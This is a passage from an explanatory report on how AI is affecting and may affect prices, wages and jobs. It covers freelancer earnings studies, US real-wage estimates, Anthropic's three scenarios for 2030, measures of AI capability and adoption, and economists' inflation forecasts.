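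The payroll studies are more convincing because they follow the same firms or workers over time. An occupation's average pay can fall because experienced people leave, even if nobody who stays earns less.

### Freelancers' jobs and earnings

AI can affect freelancers' pay sooner than employees' pay. In a 2024 study, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou examined the freelance platform Upwork in the months after ChatGPT's release. Relative to freelancers in less affected trades, those in writing and similar trades saw their monthly jobs fall by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5%. Earnings per job therefore fell by roughly 3%, either because clients paid lower rates or because the jobs were smaller. Freelancers with good records on the platform were not clearly less affected.

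Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found a much larger fall in the number of jobs clients advertised. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21% compared with work that was harder to automate. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image-creation work fell by 17%. The first study followed individual freelancers, who can replace some lost work by applying for other jobs. A fall in advertisements can hurt newcomers most, because established freelancers keep their regular clients.

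When a person still does the job, the freelancer's rate is close to the price the client pays, so the two fall together. Clients save far more on work they give to AI. Suppose a client that used to buy ten articles at $60 each now buys eight from writers at $58 each and has AI produce the other two for almost nothing.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' rate per article | $60 | $58 | −3% |
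| Client's average cost per article | $60 | $46 | −23% |
| Writers' total income from this client | $600 | $464 | −23% |

The price of an article has fallen much further than the writers' rate, but their income has fallen by as much as the price. Most of that loss doesn't show up in their rate. The lower price hardly helps them because they spend very little on articles.

Both studies cover the period soon after these tools appeared, when the tools were far less capable than they are today. They show that demand for freelancers can respond within months, but their figures probably understate the effect AI could have on the same work now.

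### Real wages in the United States

Late in 2025, pay was growing by 3.5% a year for the lowest-paid quarter of Americans and 4.5% for the highest-paid quarter, or roughly 0.8% and 1.8% after inflation. Core inflation was 3.3% in mid-2026. If pay was still growing at the same rates, the real gains had shrunk to about 0.2% and 1.2%.

AI can account for only a small part of any change in real pay. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had raised core consumer prices by 0.2 to 0.3% over a year, which lowers real pay by the same percentage unless AI also raised pay. The Danish results put the effect on pay at less than 2% over two years, or less than 1% a year, for people who use chatbots in exposed occupations. If those people are a quarter of all workers, the effect on average pay is at most about 0.25% a year in either direction.

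Together, the two ranges suggest that AI's effect on the average American real wage was between a fall of about 0.5% a year and no change. This estimate is rough because it applies Danish evidence from 2023 and 2024 to American workers in 2026 and leaves out any savings from AI that firms passed on to customers. If those savings were about 0.4% a year, the most generous reading of the industry data, AI could have raised real wages slightly.

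### Who has adjusted, and how

AI has not clearly changed most employees' pay or job security. Firms that have adjusted to it have mainly hired fewer people, which has hurt people in their early twenties trying to enter occupations exposed to AI. Some freelancers have lost both work and income.

Slower hiring can also lower young people's average pay without any employer paying less for a given job. Suppose exposed jobs pay $25 an hour and less exposed jobs pay $20. In the ADP records, of every 100 young workers in 2022, 57 were in exposed jobs and 43 in less exposed ones, so their average pay would be $22.85. By June 2026 those numbers were 51 and 47, and the average would be about $22.60, or 1% less. A young person who becomes a shop assistant instead of a programmer would earn 20% less in this example, but a study that tracks pay within each occupation would find no change.

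## Forecasts of how fast prices and wages will move

AI has so far raised some prices slightly and has not changed most employees' pay. Forecasts range from almost no change by 2030 to mass unemployment in office work. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do and how quickly employers will use it. Few cover both prices and pay.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

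*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed dated scenarios for wages. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic profits if people expect a lot from AI, and the paper uses data on Anthropic's product Claude to estimate how much work AI affects today. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and don't call them predictions.

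Their model divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of them. All other occupations, such as construction and cleaning, employ the rest, and AI does not directly affect their work. The change in the average real wage is roughly

m × d × a − ⅔ × rise in the cost of capital

where m is the share of all tasks that AI can affect, d the share of that work people actually do with AI, and a the productivity gain each time, in logarithms. In the middle scenario these are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, which multiply to a gain of 5.4%. If firms could get all the machines they wanted at a constant cost, workers would receive the whole gain, as in Caselli and Manning's theorem. But the extra demand raises the cost of capital by about 4.5%, which takes away 3 points and leaves workers with a little over 2%.

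By the paper's estimate, AI could affect 14% of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it for a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. The table shows the assumptions for the start of 2030 and the results. Output and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
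| Fall in the cost of work done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Output (GDP)** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **Average real wage** | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| **Real wage, cognitive occupations** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Real wage, other occupations** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
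| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages can be lower than they would have been without AI and still be higher than today's. Without AI, real pay in the model grows by about 6% between mid-2026 and 2030. A cognitive worker in the substantial scenario can therefore buy nearly 6% more in 2030 than in 2026, while one in the extreme scenario can buy about 6% less.

The average wage in the extreme scenario overstates how well workers do overall, because it leaves out people without jobs. All workers together earn only 0.5% more than they would without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Total pay in cognitive occupations falls by 31%. Korinek and colleagues calculate that replacing this lost income would take about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

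Workers in other occupations gain because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer, and few cognitive workers can switch into those occupations quickly. This result depends on robots not improving much before 2030, which is largely why the scenarios end then. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, but according to research the paper cites, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10–20% of their earnings.

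### How the results depend on capital and pay cuts

The wage gains shrink or disappear if capital is scarce. In the extreme scenario, if the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns as Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage is 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. If capital is available without limit at its old cost, the wage is 30% higher. They assume a larger supply of capital than five years of saving at historical rates would produce, because investors worldwide finance data centres and firms can build them in a year or two. The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is a reason to think this assumption is too high.

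They also had to assume how fast pay in cognitive occupations adjusts when demand for the work falls. The next table shows the extreme scenario under different assumptions.

| How fast cognitive pay adjusts | Real wage, cognitive occupations | Unemployment, cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −42% | 2.6% |
| Half the remaining gap each year (main assumption) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the remaining gap each year | +3% | 24.0% |

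Evidence that employers rarely cut pay suggests that wages will adjust more slowly than the main assumption implies. Korinek and colleagues expect employers to be more willing to cut pay when the change is large and permanent, and point out that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. If they are wrong, wage statistics could look healthy while almost a quarter of cognitive workers had no job.

The three scenarios don't cover every plausible outcome. Even the modest one assumes a slightly larger effect on output than Acemoglu has estimated, and none includes a financial crisis or a collapse in AI investment. The model also leaves out the loss of sales when unemployed people spend less. *Deutsche Bank asked AI if it's true* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a thought experiment centred on that loss, which the financial newsletter Citrini Research wrote as if from 2028. In the thought experiment,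 layoffs reduce spending, firms respond by automating more, and unemployment reaches 10.2%, close to Anthropic's extreme scenario but about two years sooner.

### The pace of capability and the pace of adoption

AI's abilities are growing much faster than its use at work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons grow about threefold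 a year at the earlier rate and tenfold at the later one.

These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Much office work is closer to these judgement tasks than to programming, so time horizons probably overstate how soon AI could take over a typical office job.

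The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. It measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best score was 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Adoption figures are lower and harder to interpret. In late 2025, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Korinek and colleagues. A survey of business economists, reported in WICPA's *Survey* (2026), found in January that 15% of their companies used AI widely, 35% used it moderately and 48% had pilot projects. Companies that employ economists are probably larger than average, and a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little. This is why Korinek and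 colleagues start their scenarios with people using AI for only 10% of the work it can affect.

In their extreme scenario, that share grows sixfold by 2030, or about 67% a year, while the share of tasks AI can affect grows less than fourfold. Even the most dramatic forecast therefore depends more on faster adoption than on wider capability.

Adoption of AI can lag and then jump. Suppose a company pays a freelancer $1,000 for a project. An attempt by AI costs $20, checking it costs $100, and if the attempt fails, the company still pays the freelancer. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs $1,095 on average, so the company goes straight to the freelancer. At 41.3%, it costs $707. The company starts to save once AI succeeds more than 12% of the time. If checking costs $450, however, the success rate has to exceed 47%, and even the best model of November 2026 isn't worth trying.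 Trades where mistakes are easy to spot may therefore switch to AI within months, and other trades may take years.

### What economists and the public expect

Most surveys of economists ask about total inflation rather than AI's contribution to it. An exception is a 2026 survey by the National Association for Business Economics (NABE), an American professional body, in which 81% of respondents expected the AI build-out to add to inflation over the next year. That figure does not show how large an increase they expected.

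In September 2026, NABE (2026) asked 151 members when inflation would return to the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Nearly 95% expected no return before the second half of 2027, and 45% expected none before the second half of 2028. Members were still optimistic that AI would raise productivity, but evidently didn't expect it to lower inflation soon. Much of their concern about inflation has causes other than AI. ConstructConnect's *Inflation Could Accelerate According to NABE Survey* (2026) reports that members' median inflation forecast rose from 2.7% in March to 3.6% in June, and attributes the increase partly to energy prices and conflict in the Middle East.

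The *US Economic Survey* (2026) from SIFMA, a trade association for the American securities industry, polled economists at financial firms in June and July. Their median forecasts for core inflation were 3.2% in 2026 and 2.5% in 2027. If prices halved every two years, as Altman pictured in 2021, they would fall by about 29% a year. If core inflation matched the SIFMA forecasts and pay for the lowest-paid quarter of Americans kept growing at its late-2025 rate of 3.5%, their real gain would rise from about 0.3% in 2026 to 1% in 2027, without any help from AI.

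One forecast covers electricity, whose price AI affects. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* that data centres will add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to American inflation in 2030 through electricity bills. The estimate depends on how many data centres companies build and how heavily they use them. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, the added inflation comes to between $20 and $65.

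The build-out could also end abruptly. The macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) expected growth to continue, and most often said the next recession would start in 2029 or later. They thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Chips and power equipment would then become cheaper while unemployment rose, and people could lose their jobs because AI had disappointed investors rather than because it could do their work.

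There is less to report on jobs and pay. The American executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI to have little net effect on employment in the near term. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do eight kinds of work as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The survey didn't include wage forecasts.

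Of those adults, 52% expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. About 30% thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time those tasks take. Korinek and colleagues fed their model the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive wages 0.6% higher than without AI and other wages 6.4% higher. These wage figures depend on the model's assumptions as much as on the public's answers, because the model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't cover.

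### Whether prices or pay move first

Anthropic's scenarios can't resolve this question because they contain only real quantities. The model measures wages in units of what the economy produces, and sets the price of that output at 1. A real wage that is 2% higher could mean 2% more pay at the same prices, or the same pay with prices about 2% lower. Prices respond before pay in the model only because Korinek and colleagues assumed that firms pass on savings immediately, while pay in cognitive occupations takes years to adjust.

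Korinek and Suh's simulations have the same limitation, and so does Barnett's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045. The table compares the forecasts that give a date or a rate.

| Forecast | Period | Assumption about adoption | What moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | to 2030 | people use AI for 20%, 40% or 60% of the work it can affect | no answer, real quantities only |
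| Barnett | to 2045 and 2125 | no adoption rate, but allows for laws and distrust that slow AI's use | no answer, real quantities only |
| Altman (2021) | decades | AI powerful enough to join the workforce | both fall, in no stated order |
| Kay and colleagues | 2030 | a range of data-centre construction and use | covers electricity prices only |
| NABE and SIFMA | 2026 to 2028 | none stated | covers total inflation, not AI's effect on pay |
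| Euro-area firms surveyed by the European Central Bank | one year | each firm's own use of AI | prices, upwards |

Only the euro-area survey covered both prices and wages at the same firms. Heavy users of AI expected to raise prices faster than non-users did, and this gap was larger than any gap in expected wage growth. A larger effect on prices than on wages would reduce workers' purchasing power, but the survey can't show whether AI caused the difference.

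Deutsche Bank asked three AI systems a similar question about American inflation, Lichtenberg reports. All three forecast that AI would most likely make little difference within a year. They gave a 20% to 40% chance that it would raise inflation and a 5% chance that it would lower it a lot. They gave lower inflation a higher chance over five years than over one. The bank's economists noted that the systems had learned from economists' writing, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

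The timing in Anthropic's scenarios fits this order, even though the model does not include money prices. Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. If that is right, workers will have been paying more for laptops and electricity for at least a year before most of AI's effect on their pay arrives.
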